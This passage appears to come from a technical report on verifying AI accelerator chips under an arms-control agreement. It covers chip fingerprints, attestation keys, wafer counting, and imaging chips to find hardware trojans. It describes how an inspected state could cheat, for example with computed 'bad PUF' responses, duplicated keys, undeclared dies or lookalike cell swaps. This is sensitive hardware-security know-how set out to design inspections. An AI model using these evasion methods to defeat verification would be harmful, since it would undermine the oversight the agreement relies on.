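6. They run the same test on a chip that they own and keep under seal. If its fingerprint has changed too, the fault may lie in their equipment.
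7. They repeat any failed test with new seeds. If a chip passes, they update its record. If it fails again, they seal it and take it away for closer examination.

The races take only a few seconds, so inspectors would spend most of the time connecting the equipment and warming the chips. Liquid-cooled accelerators would be particularly awkward, since inspectors would have to keep the coolant running while they replaced the host. The state would also lose the use of the servers during the test, and might reasonably object to inspectors attaching a computer to hardware that holds confidential models. It could erase the accelerators' memory beforehand without affecting these fingerprints.

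The procedure depends on the state's cooperation. The firmware must let inspectors run their programs and halt the clock, and the board must have somewhere to attach the probe. An agreement would have to require these features, because a state could otherwise refuse access on technical grounds.

### What a match establishes

If a chip passes the test, inspectors have good evidence that it is the unit they enrolled and that it was in the room at the time. The test would expose a replica or an unregistered chip with a copied key. Inspectors would still not know what the enrolled chip had been doing between visits.

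A match also can't show that the chip was unmodified at enrolment, since a chip with a trojan has a fingerprint as distinctive as any other. Firmware can change without changing the fingerprint, so inspectors have to check the firmware separately.

A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match. The state may have substituted the chip, but the chip could also have aged unusually fast, or a technician could have damaged it during a repair. Inspectors can distinguish these explanations only by examining the chip itself, so an agreement should let them remove it before the state can replace or destroy it.

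## Who issues a chip's identity, and whether inspectors can trust it

During a visit, inspectors can use a fingerprint to match a chip to its enrolment record, but between visits they would rely mostly on the chip's signature. The chip gets its signing key at manufacture, often in a factory inspectors have never entered. The signature's reliability depends on who ran that factory and whether they kept a copy of the key.

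### How an H100 proves what it is

Nvidia has documented an attestation scheme for the H100, which works as follows.

1. Each chip leaves the factory with its own pair of keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and anyone may know the public one.
2. Nvidia signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine H100.
3. Whoever wants to check the chip sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce, so that a recording of an old answer won't work.
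4. The chip collects up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings and signs them together with the nonce.
5. The checker uses the public key to verify the signature, then verifies the certificate, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked that certificate, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the checker gets back, including the nonce, the certificate's expiry date and the reason for any revocation.

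A chip company can keep its most valuable key, the root key, offline and still issue certificates at its factories. NVIDIA describes how this works for a security chip in its network switches. The root key certifies an intermediate key at headquarters, the intermediate key certifies a signing authority at each manufacturing site, and that authority certifies the devices. Anyone checking a device needs only the root's public key in advance and can follow the signatures up to it. If a factory key is stolen, the company can replace it without replacing the root. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates for a network card. The factory writes the fourth into the card, and the card generates the fifth and sixth each time it starts.

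The checker depends on Nvidia for the certificate, the revocation status, the reference values and the firmware. Nvidia also decides what to measure in the chip, since measuring everything would be impractical.

### Caliptra, an open design

Inspectors could read the design of an open-source security block for themselves. The best-known one for data center chips is Caliptra, and AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to its specification. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips and AMD in its server chips. Caliptra covers about a quarter of a square millimetre, equivalent to 0.03 percent of an H100's die.

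A Caliptra chip starts from a random 512-bit seed, which the factory stores in encrypted form in fuses, tiny links that can be written only once. The chip derives its first key pair from the seed, and the manufacturer certifies the public half. Each later stage of start-up gets a new secret, roughly

next secret = keyed hash of (current secret, hash of the next firmware)

If someone changes the firmware, the chip derives a different secret and so a different signing key. Unlocking the chip's debugging features also changes the key. Altered firmware therefore can't sign as the approved version if the hardware calculates the hashes correctly.

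The specification does not cover how a foundry builds the block into a chip, what happens during packaging and testing, or attacks that involve opening the package. A state with its own chip industry has the most freedom at these stages.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that something with access to the private key signed the nonce after the inspectors sent it. The certificate proves that the manufacturer's signing authority approved the matching public key. Neither proves that the usage counter is accurate or that the chip has no hidden circuits, because a chip with a trojan can hold a genuine key.

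A certified key may not be stored in a chip. To get a certificate, a new chip sends its public key to the factory's signing authority. CHIPS Alliance warns that an attacker positioned between the chip and the signing authority could submit a different key. The attacker would then have a genuine certificate for a key stored on an ordinary computer.

A certificate may also not identify a single device. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) gives the example of smartphones, whose makers often load the same key into large batches of phones. The key proves the model without letting anyone track the owner. An agreement would have to rule out shared keys for accelerators.

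### What a factory could do for the inspected state

If the foundry or packaging plant works for the inspected state, its staff may be able to copy keys as they install them. Richardson distinguishes three ways of creating a device's key, each of which exposes the key to different people.

| Origin of the private key | Who could have a copy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The chip generates it | Nobody, if the chip works properly | The chip's random number generator |
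| Factory equipment generates it and writes it into the chip | The factory | The equipment and its operators |
| The chip derives it from a seed that the silicon supplier installed | The supplier and the company that builds the device | Every place that stores the seeds |

A dishonest designer can weaken a chip's key generator, for example with a doping trojan like the one Becker and colleagues described, even though generating the key on the chip looks like the safest option.

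A factory could also give two chips one identity by writing the same seed into both. The chips would derive the same key pair, and one certificate would work for both. CHIPS Alliance tells manufacturers to consider whether their own equipment could do this.

A factory can keep chips off the register without using any cryptography, by not presenting them for enrolment. Certificates can't reveal these chips because nobody ever requests a signature from them.

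### Fingerprints calculated from a stored secret

An electrical fingerprint should expose two chips that share a key, but the state may be able to fake that too. Rührmair and van Dijk, in *PUFs in Security Protocols* (2013), studied this problem. The PUFs, or physically unclonable functions, in their paper receive a number called the challenge and return a response. In what they call a "bad PUF", the response r to a challenge c comes from a calculation and not from variation in the silicon:

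r = g(s, c)

Here s is a secret seed stored in the chip, and g is a pseudorandom function. Without the seed, nobody can in practice tell its outputs from random numbers. The maker knows the seed, so it can calculate every response on any computer. Inspectors who query the chip see responses that look random and differ from those of other chips, as they would expect from a genuine fingerprint.

A state could derive every chip's seed from its serial number and one master secret, and then any decoy with that secret could give the responses expected from any chip. The decoy would have to add some errors, because genuine fingerprints vary slightly between readings, and it might also have to make those errors vary realistically with temperature.

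Rührmair and van Dijk describe other kinds of bad PUF. One contains a genuine fingerprint circuit and a memory that records every challenge, and it outputs that record when it receives a secret number. That would defeat the precaution of keeping the enrolment seeds secret from the state. Another, the "Marionette PUF", sends each challenge to its maker and returns whatever response the maker chooses.

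Rührmair and van Dijk's argument assumes that the maker is dishonest and that the other party can reach the circuit only through its digital interface. A trusted authority could record genuine responses in advance, but they object that this would not reveal added hardware, such as a memory that logs challenges. They also say that users who had to consult an authority every time wouldn't need the PUF. Opening the circuit to look for changes would destroy it, they add, and the maker might have disguised the changes. They had products such as bank cards in mind. Two of these objections matter less under a treaty, because inspectors already act as a central authority and can sacrifice some chips, but the objection about added hardware still applies.

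The paper mostly covers protocols for exchanging secrets and leaves identification for later work. But it notes that a manufacturer could use a bad PUF to impersonate the hardware afterwards, which is the risk inspectors face.

In *Universally Composable Secure Computation with (Malicious) Physically Uncloneable Functions* (2013), Ostrovsky, Scafuro and colleagues independently developed an equivalent model. They showed that two parties can compute securely even with malicious PUFs, provided a PUF can't contact its maker after the maker hands it over. That assumption would fail under a treaty, because the chips stay in the inspected state's buildings. Inspectors would get more use from the paper's advice to rely only on PUFs they have made themselves or obtained from a trusted source.

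Later papers consider stronger attacks. In *On the Security of PUF Protocols under Bad PUFs and PUFs-inside-PUFs Attacks*, Rührmair adds attackers who modify a PUF or put one inside another. *Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions* (2025) drops the assumption that a malicious PUF cannot communicate with the outside.

Even a genuine fingerprint may be unsafe if the state measures it before inspectors do. *TREVERSE* (2018) deals with physical unclonable functions (PUFs) simple enough for whoever enrols them to build a complete software model. A fab could build such a model while testing the wafers, before any inspector sees the chips.

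How easily a designer could fake an accelerator's fingerprint depends on how inspectors take it. A designer could easily replace a block of start-up memory with a calculated pattern. Timing races would be harder to fake because they use the same processing units as ordinary programs, so the designer would have to falsify the results without disturbing other work. Impedance, if it proves able to identify accelerators, would avoid this problem because inspectors measure it with their own analyser rather than through a digital interface that could substitute a calculated answer.

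### Enrolment under the inspectors' control

Inspectors can make the factory's copy of a key useless by helping to create a new one. Caliptra already offers this to buyers who fear that someone copied a chip's seed before delivery. The buyer has the chip store up to 32 bytes of new random data, called field entropy, in spare fuses. When the chip next restarts, it derives a new key from the seed and this data. CHIPS Alliance advises the buyer to register that key and then reject any other key certified by the factory identity.

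If inspectors supplied the random data, neither side could calculate the key alone, because the state would know at most the seed and the inspectors would know only their own data. This would also protect the state, because dishonest inspectors couldn't forge a chip's signature to accuse the state of cheating.

The method assumes that no attacker can impersonate the chip during enrolment or read the added data later. Inspectors can secure enrolment by connecting the chip to their own tester, away from any network. Keeping the data secret afterwards is harder, because Caliptra encrypts the fuses with a key that is built into the design and shared by every chip of its class. A dishonest designer would know that key. The state would probably have to destroy a chip to read its fuses under a microscope, so it would have the chip's own key but no working chip to use it with. A hidden circuit that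 leaked the data electronically would be much more useful to the state, since it would work on every chip in the production run.

Enrolling chips at the packaging plant's final test is a good compromise, because the die and memory are by then sealed together and no finished chip has left. If inspectors enrol dies earlier, on the wafer, the packaging plant can still swap them, and if they wait for the first power-up in a data center, chips can disappear on the way. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a manufacturing stage, in which the factory writes the seed, and a later production stage, in which someone can add field entropy. Inspectors could watch the factory write the seed, then add the field entropy themselves.

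This would be a large but manageable operation. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, or about 4,100 a day. If recording 100 timing fingerprints took 39 minutes per chip, as it would with Tee and Happel's method on an H200, inspectors would need about 110 test stations running day and night.

### Taking signing authority from the designer

A chip's designer normally signs both the chip's certificates and its firmware. Inspectors can stop relying on the designer's certificates without changing any chips, by keeping their own list of enrolled keys and rejecting all others.

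Firmware is more difficult because the chip itself controls which signatures it accepts. Baker and colleagues point out that cryptographic systems commonly allow keys to be revoked. But Richardson explains that the key used to check the first updatable firmware is usually permanent, because manufacturers burn it into the chip. If existing chips couldn't accept a new authority, the parties might have to replace them or do without this safeguard. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. A chip could also be designed to report that it had revoked the old key while still accepting it.

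New chips could require two signatures on their firmware. Caliptra checks for one from the manufacturer and one from the owner, and if the owner's key is recorded in the fuses, the chip won't start without the owner's signature. Under a treaty, the inspecting party could hold the owner's key. Neither the manufacturer nor the inspectors could then install new firmware alone, which should ease the inspected state's fear of foreign spying or a remote shutdown.

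The second key would need protection from both sides. Richardson describes a method for splitting a key into n pieces so that any k of them can reconstruct it. If each rival held two of five pieces, a neutral state held the fifth, and any three could reconstruct the key, neither rival could sign or block an update alone. The keepers of the root key for the internet's domain name system store their pieces in a vault. When the vault once failed to open, someone had to drill it. A thief would also have to drill, which takes time and leaves obvious damage.

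Inspectors also need reference values that don't come from the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides produce them together by emulating an approved start-up on a system that keeps the state's code confidential.

### Counting wafers and dies

Only a production count can reveal chips that nobody presented for enrolment. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring from fabrication onward, halt production at any facility where monitoring wasn't feasible, and allow a limit on total annual output.

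Inspectors can count the wafers that enter and leave a fab, but they also need to know how many dies work. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with room for 140 dies each, or 1.4 million dies. If half of them work, it has 700,000 working dies. If it declares a yield of 45 percent, it reports only 630,000 and can keep 70,000 undeclared. At two dies each, that is enough for 35,000 Ascend 950s, with the computing power of about 17,500 H100s. Outsiders could hardly call 45 percent implausible, since Morgan Stanley put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B at 30 percent in 2025 and expected 70 percent by 2027.

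The count therefore has to include rejected dies. Inspectors could require the fab to keep every reject until they had counted it and watched it being destroyed. They would also have to check that the rejects came from the declared wafers, because the fab could use scrap from another product to make up for missing dies.

A fab might also make AI dies on wafers it had declared as phone chips. According to notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI chips are easy to distinguish by their large memory and specialised arithmetic units. Scher and colleagues, however, say that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside. Both could be right, since an inspector can learn far more from a die's layout than from a sealed package.

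Memory gives inspectors a second way to count accelerators. The website's notes recommend monitoring HBM production as well as logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly. If a state had used more HBM than its declared accelerators contained, it would have to explain the difference. However, Epoch expects about half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use a slower type of memory, and a count of HBM would miss those chips.

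Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. It says this practice is expensive, open to abuse and probably unsuited to millions of chips. A treaty could fund more inspectors than a chip company would, but bribery would remain a risk. If counting proved unworkable, the fallback in the website's notes is to ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to visit the fabs, but they would look for any AI chips instead of reconciling totals.

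### A chip from TSMC and a chip from SMIC

Whether the factory's records help depends on which side the designer and the foundry are on.

| Chip and location | Inspectors | Whom the inspectors must trust | Value of the maker's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia design, TSMC die, in China | American | Nvidia and its suppliers | High, unless China extracts keys |
| Nvidia design, TSMC die, in the United States | Chinese | Nvidia, and TSMC's independence from its customer | Low |
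| Huawei design, TSMC die, in China | American | Huawei for keys, TSMC for the number of dies | Low, but an outside count exists |
| Huawei design, SMIC die, in China | American | Huawei and SMIC | Little more than the state's own word |

American inspectors checking Nvidia chips in China would be in nearly the same position as an ordinary customer, because Nvidia issued the chips' identities before China received them. Inspectors would still have to worry about extracted keys and security flaws, and China would have to trust that Nvidia had not built a way to spy into the chips.

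For an Ascend chip made at SMIC, the Chinese state controls the design, the dies and the keys, so inspectors have to create their own evidence by enrolling the chips and counting production. Chinese inspectors in an American data center would have almost the same problem. TSMC is an outside company, but Nvidia is one of its most important customers, and Beijing is unlikely to regard a Taiwanese company as neutral.

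A foundry in a third country could count the dies, record their fingerprints and install keys before shipping them. This would confirm how many chips exist and that each has its own identity, but it would not remove a trojan that the designer had put in the layout, because a foundry makes the design it is given. No foundry is an obvious candidate, because the few companies that can make leading accelerators are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and China is building its own industry to avoid depending on them. The United States would also have to relax the export controls that keep such foundries from making Huawei's AI chips.

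The parties could instead have only a small security chip made elsewhere. It doesn't need an advanced process, so many more countries could manufacture it. The packaging plant would mount it beside the accelerator's die, and inspectors could trust its key and random numbers. But its only information about the accelerator would be what the accelerator sent it. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat a separate security chip by intercepting its connections, which is why Caliptra is built into the main die. The state might also move the security chip to another accelerator. Both attacks would be harder if the foreign part performed a function the accelerator needs to run, such as controlling its memory, though the state would then depend on a foreign supplier for every chip.

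### Chips made before the agreement

Inspectors can't watch the manufacture of chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest locating these chips through declarations and physical inspections, then monitoring them.

Many Nvidia chips could be enrolled quickly because they already have keys. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who says Nvidia's documentation shows that the key needed for location checks is already in its processors. American inspectors could also ask Nvidia for a list of the certificates it had issued. If the same certificate turned up at two sites, they would know someone had copied a key. They could also look for any chip whose certificate was on the list but had not turned up at any site.

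A state may not want to declare all its chips. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Declaring those chips could expose the smuggling routes and invite demands to return them. An agreement could offer an amnesty for chips declared before a deadline and treat any undeclared chips found later as violations.

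Older Ascends would be the hardest to enrol, since Huawei and SMIC made them without outside supervision. Inspectors could compare SMIC's past wafer records with Huawei's sales records, but the state controls both sets of records. They would do better to treat each chip as having no identity until they had photographed it, recorded its fingerprint and attached their own tamper-evident tag. They should do this in person. According to Tavenner's interview, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, studied ways to locate exported chips and found that inspections by video or mail were not secure enough.

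## Opening and imaging chips to find alterations

A chip can hold a genuine key, match its enrolled fingerprint and still contain a hidden circuit. Inspectors can look for one by photographing the inside of the chip and comparing the pictures with the design. Laboratories already do this in patent disputes to check whether one company's chip contains another's circuit. According to von Rekowski (2026, *Patentstreit*), Fraunhofer EMFT, a research institute in Munich, also uses the method to look for tampering.

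### Delayering a chip

A die's transistors lie beneath a stack of metal wiring, and a microscope pointed at the top shows only the uppermost wires. Delayering removes the stack one layer at a time, which destroys the chip.

1. Technicians take the die out of its package, for example by dissolving the plastic in strong acid. With an accelerator, they would also have to separate the logic die from the memory and from the base that connects the two.
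2. They strip off the top layer with an etching plasma or with precise grinding and polishing machines, and stop when they reach the next layer of wires.
3. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and builds up a greyscale picture point by point. Each picture covers a tiny area, so the microscope takes thousands of them.
4. Software stitches the pictures into one image of the layer and corrects the distortions.
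5. The technicians strip off that layer and repeat the process until they reach the transistors.
6. Software traces the wires and the vias, which are the vertical links between layers, and saves their outlines in GDSII, a standard file format for chip layouts. Inspectors can then lay the result over the designer's own file and look for differences.

Stripping a layer evenly is difficult. Kovac and Zweifel, who work on delayering at Fraunhofer EMFT, explain that layers are now only a few tens of nanometres thick and that a laboratory has to expose each one uniformly across several millimetres. They have prepared chips made on processes as fine as 7 nanometres. An H100's die is almost 3 centimetres across, nearly a million times the thickness of a 30-nanometre layer. If the polishing is slightly uneven, one side of the image shows one layer of wires and the other side shows the layer below.

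Inspectors who only want to see the transistors can avoid most of this by working from the back. They grind and etch away the silicon until they reach the lowest layer, and leave the wiring in place. One set of images then shows every standard cell in the chip's logic. The images don't show most of the wiring, so this shortcut would miss a trojan that only rerouted wires in the upper layers.

### A blind test on four chips

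In the best public test of this approach, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had the chips and their layout files. Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. This produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and file that a dishonest fab would.

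He made ten changes to the file for each chip. In four places, the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a working cell, as if a fab had added logic. In the other six, the file named a different cell from the one on the chip, as if a fab had swapped them. The four chips had 3.4 million cells in total, and the colleagues who searched for the 40 changes did not know what or where they were.

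The searchers milled and etched each chip from the back and took several thousand images. Their software searched for added cells by looking for vias where the layout file showed filler. It searched for swapped cells by comparing each cell with another of the same type on the same chip. The searchers therefore needed a layout file they could trust, but not a reference chip.

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three they missed were swaps on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised 517 false alarms, partly because of dust and debris, which affected 161 cells. On the smallest chip, one speck or hair could hide a whole row. Puschner called the results grounds for "cautious optimism". The team expected better results with a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips.

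The experiment did not show whether the three misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves, so Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in 2026. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, which appear as bright dots, and combined 50 examples of each cell type into a clean average. Their software then checked whether any other type fitted a cell better than the one named in the file, and it found every planted swap.

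| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged, in square millimetres | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Swaps found by Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Their false alarms for swaps | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Swaps found by Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
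| Their false alarms for swaps | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The newer method produced many false alarms at 65 nanometres because the software misidentified bright flaws in those images as vias. The older method compares whole pictures and is less affected by such flaws, so the researchers recommend using both.

### Cells that look the same from the back

The method could still miss some swaps despite its perfect score, because Moos placed his changes at random, and a fab that wanted to avoid detection would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared all the cell types of equal width in each chip's library and found pairs with different functions but identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none. In tests on the five pairs at 28 nanometres, their software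 usually failed to detect when one cell replaced the other.

The vias are in the same places, so a sharper microscope would not solve this. Removing layers from the front would help with some pairs, but the hardest pairs also have their contacts in the same positions. Electron-microscope techniques that show differences in doping might tell these pairs apart, but they cost much more.

The problem may be worse in accelerators. The average similarity between cells' via patterns, where 1 means identical, was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues expect similarity to keep rising as cells become smaller and more regular, but they tested only one library at 28 nanometres and none near the 5-nanometre class used for the H100.

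Designers can prevent the problem with little effect on the chip by leaving the lookalikes out. The researchers set their layout software to exclude the nine cell types in the five pairs and laid out a small processor again. The area grew by 0.013 percent, and timing and power changed by less than 0.05 percent. A fab could still put one of the banned cells into the chip, but it would have to replace a cell that looked different, and the change would be visible in the images.

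### How long an accelerator would take

The four test chips were tiny. Suppose inspectors want to image an 800-square-millimetre die, slightly smaller than an H100's, with one pixel for every 5 nanometres. The closest wires on SMIC's N+3 process repeat every 32.5 nanometres, so each wire would be about three pixels wide, which is barely enough. The number of pixels in one layer would be

800 mm² ÷ (5 nm)² = 8 × 10¹⁴ nm² ÷ 25 nm² = 3.2 × 10¹³

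or 32 trillion. A microscope that recorded 100 million pixels a second would need 3.7 days, and the image would fill 32 terabytes at one byte per pixel. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips. A single microscope would take about a year to image that many, not counting the time needed to prepare each layer.

Puschner and colleagues worked much more slowly than this. At the rate they imaged their 28-nanometre chip, a single layer of the accelerator would take 3.4 years to image.

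Baker and colleagues suggest ways to shorten the process. Inspectors could open many copies of the same chip, strip each down to a different layer and image them all at once. With 100 chips and 100 microscopes, they would be back to 3.7 days. The chips would cost about $3 million at the H100's 2025 price, and the microscopes would almost certainly cost more. This approach assumes that the copies are identical. If the state had altered a single layer in only one chip in ten, the copy that inspectors stripped to that layer would have a 10 percent chance of being an altered one.

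They could also use microscopes with many beams. Some machines that write masks for chip factories have 260,000 beams, so large numbers are possible in principle. A microscope with 100 beams, each recording 100 million pixels a second, could image a full layer in 53 minutes.

Imaging only the parts of the chip that an agreement relies on saves the most time. The Caliptra security block covers about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 10 billion pixels per layer. One single-beam microscope could image a layer in 100 seconds and all 100 layers in under three hours. Even at the pace of Puschner and colleagues, a layer would take about nine hours.

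A small block would also produce a manageable number of false alarms. If half of an H100's 80 billion transistors were in standard cells with an average of 20 transistors each, the chip would have 2 billion cells. At the rate of Dorschel and colleagues' 28-nanometre test, their software would wrongly flag about 124,000 of them. At a minute each, an analyst would need about a year of working days to check them. A security block at the same density would have about 1.2 million cells and produce roughly 75 false alarms. Imaging a second copy would eliminate most false alarms caused by dust, since dust is unlikely to land in the same place twice.

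Inspectors would also have to image the usage counters and the wires that feed the block, which lie outside it. If those wires crossed 20 millimetres of the die, imaging a strip 0.1 millimetres wide along them would add 2 square millimetres to the area, or 13 minutes per layer. The state would probably prefer this to a full scan, which would reveal the design of its entire accelerator.

Inspectors could also scan the block to check the code in the boot ROM. Baker and colleagues point out that attestation relies on firmware to report on itself, so malicious firmware could hide itself. In many chips, each bit of the ROM is stored as a connection that is either present or missing. Inspectors can read these bits from the images and compare them with the code the state has disclosed.

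### X-rays, infrared and lasers

Delayering destroys the chip being examined, so inspectors have to assume that the chips left in the racks match it. Several other methods may be able to image a chip without taking it apart, but they would have to resolve wires about 16 nanometres wide to show the finest wiring in a current accelerator.

| Method | Finest detail | Area covered in a published test | Equipment |
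|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray ptychography | 4 to 27 nanometres | 1,000 square micrometres in 11 hours | Synchrotron |
| Laboratory X-ray tomography | 75 to 80 nanometres | About 360 square micrometres in 10 hours | Modified electron microscope with an X-ray detector |
| Infrared photography | About 1 micrometre | A die 8 millimetres wide in several seconds | Modified digital camera and infrared lamps |
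| Laser logic-state imaging | Changes to single logic elements on programmable chips | Part of the die per snapshot | Laser microscope, with control of the chip's clock and power |

**X-ray ptychography** is the only one of these methods that can show the finest wires. A narrow X-ray beam hits the chip at many overlapping spots, and a computer works out the structure from how the X-rays scatter. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. In 2017, Mirko Holler and colleagues reached a resolution of 14.6 nanometres at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a building-sized machine that produces intense X-rays). They later achieved 18.9 nanometres on a 16-nanometre chip with a technique better suited to flat samples. By 2024 they had reached 4 nanometres.

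The method is very slow. Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, scanned a 26-by-38-micrometre area of a 16-nanometre chip at about 200 positions from each of 2,000 angles. At a tenth of a second per exposure, the scan took 11.1 hours. An 800-square-millimetre die would take about 1,000 years at that rate. The researchers then used a neural network to reconstruct the image from 125 angles, which would reduce the die's scanning time to 63 years.

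For a security block the size of Caliptra, the shorter scan would take about a week. Reconstructing the image would take longer on the hardware that Kang and colleagues used. Their software needed almost an hour on two older data center GPUs to reconstruct a patch about 4 micrometres wide, and the block has room for some 13,000 such patches. With 100 pairs of GPUs, the work would take about five days. Inspectors would also have to show that the software's neural network preserves small irregularities. It fills in missing information by favouring physically plausible structures, so it might smooth away a trojan.

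An accelerator might not survive the process anyway. At the X-ray energy Kang and colleagues used, a few tens of micrometres of silicon absorb most of the beam, but a die is typically several hundred micrometres thick. Inspectors would have to grind the die down first or use more penetrating X-rays, which show fine detail less clearly.

**Laboratory X-ray tomography** does not need a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an electron microscope modified so that its beam strikes a thin platinum film on the back of a chip and produces X-rays there. The team's new detector cut the scanning time for one small region from 240 hours to 10, and they estimate that two hours would have been enough. The chip came from a 130-nanometre process, with wires ten times as wide as the finest in an AI accelerator. The team had to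 thin it to about 12 micrometres, so this method destroys the chip too. According to Fonseca and colleagues, commercial X-ray tools have a resolution of only 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Inspectors could use those tools to look for extra dies or misplaced memory in a package, but not to examine circuits.

**Infrared photography** is much cheaper and leaves the chip working. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared at wavelengths slightly above 1,000 nanometres. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) removed the infrared filter from ordinary digital cameras and photographed chips through the back while the chips were still attached to their boards. An accelerator's die usually sits face down in its package, so inspectors could do the same after removing the cooling plate and any lid.

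The photographs show large structures such as memory arrays, but not individual logic gates. At the H100's transistor density, one pixel in Huang's sharpest photographs would cover about 125 transistors. Yang and colleagues' 91-cell trojan would occupy about 15 pixels if each cell had 20 transistors, and it would be hard to tell from ordinary logic.

Huang proposes combining the camera with self-tests that cover the smaller features. A trojan that faked the right answers to a well-designed test would need extra circuitry, perhaps enough for the camera to see. He estimates that a fairly simple test would be enough at 28 nanometres, and that finer processes would need more elaborate ones. But the combination fails if a dishonest designer wrote the self-test.

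Infrared photographs would still help inspectors link the chips in the racks to the few they had delayered. A 24-megapixel camera could cover an 800-square-millimetre die at Huang's best resolution in about 26 photographs, each with an exposure of several seconds. If the floor plan matched that of a delayered chip, inspectors could rule out a die of a different design. They could also count the processing units, which would help them estimate the top speed of a chip that the state had declared slow.

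**Laser logic-state imaging** shows whether a chip's transistors are on or off, as well as where they are. In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) stopped a chip's clock, made its supply voltage rise and fall slightly at a steady rate, and scanned a laser across the back of the chip. Transistors that are on reflect the laser differently from those that are off, so the scan captures the chip's state. A dormant trojan shows up without being triggered. The team detected small changes on programmable chips made at 28 and 20 nanometres. The microscope they used costs roughly a million dollars, according to Huang.

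An accelerator would be harder to inspect this way. The laser also uses infrared light, which makes a spot about a micrometre wide with ordinary lenses. Special lenses pressed against the silicon can make the spot several times smaller, but it would still cover several of an H100's transistors. The method compares each chip with a snapshot of one known to be clean, taken with the clock stopped at the same point. If the inspected state designed the chip, inspectors may never have a clean one. They could instead use the disclosed design to simulate which transistors should be on, then compare the snapshot with the simulation.

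None of these methods shows wrong doping in a transistor directly, although a laser scan might reveal a gate that never changes its state.

### When the inspected state designed the chip

Both studies of the four test chips assume that the layout file can be trusted. A match between the chip and the file shows only that the fab made what the designer drew. If the inspected state designed the chip, the file itself may contain the trojan, so inspectors also have to work out what the circuit does and decide whether it should be doing that.

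Inspectors would begin with circuit extraction, which turns the images back into a netlist of components and connections. Software identifies each cell and follows its wires from layer to layer. Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025) describe RESEC, a project to develop this whole process for chips made at 40 nanometres and below. On an entire accelerator, even very accurate software would make many errors. If each of 2 billion cells had four connections and the software misread one connection in a million, the netlist would contain 8,000 mistakes. At the same error rate, the netlist of a security block with 1.2 million cells would contain about five.

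Inspectors would also have to check the cell library. Puschner and colleagues' software learned from the chip itself what each type of cell looked like. If the state mislabelled a type throughout its layout file, all the examples would match each other and the software would raise no alarm. A library usually has only a few hundred types, so engineers could confirm each one's function by studying its transistors by hand. They could also identify lookalike cells at the same time. An agreement could ban those cells from the security block, and inspectors could search the layout file for them.

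Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also check the layout by rerunning the design software on the disclosed source and seeing whether it produces the same layout. For a modern chip, this can take between 20,000 and 100,000 processor cores. The software may also produce a different layout each time, because its makers gave up repeatability to gain speed. A small block would need far less computing power, so inspectors could probably run the software in a slower, repeatable way.

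With a reliable netlist, inspectors can use formal verification to check whether the design obeys specified rules. One rule might be that the usage counter goes up after every operation, whatever the data. Another might be that the secret key affects nothing outside the block except signatures. A proof would rule out any violation of the rule it covers, even one set off by a 128-bit trigger, but it would not rule out other alterations. For example, proving the counter rule would not reveal a circuit that leaks the key through the chip's power draw.

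Baker and colleagues say formal verification is labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex designs, which is another reason to keep the security block small. They expected AI to reduce the work, and AI has since become much better at writing formal proofs. The AI assistant VeriChat has already searched for backdoors in this way, but it worked from source code with meaningful signal names. A netlist extracted from images has no such names, so an AI tool would first have to work out which gates form the counter and which form the boot check.

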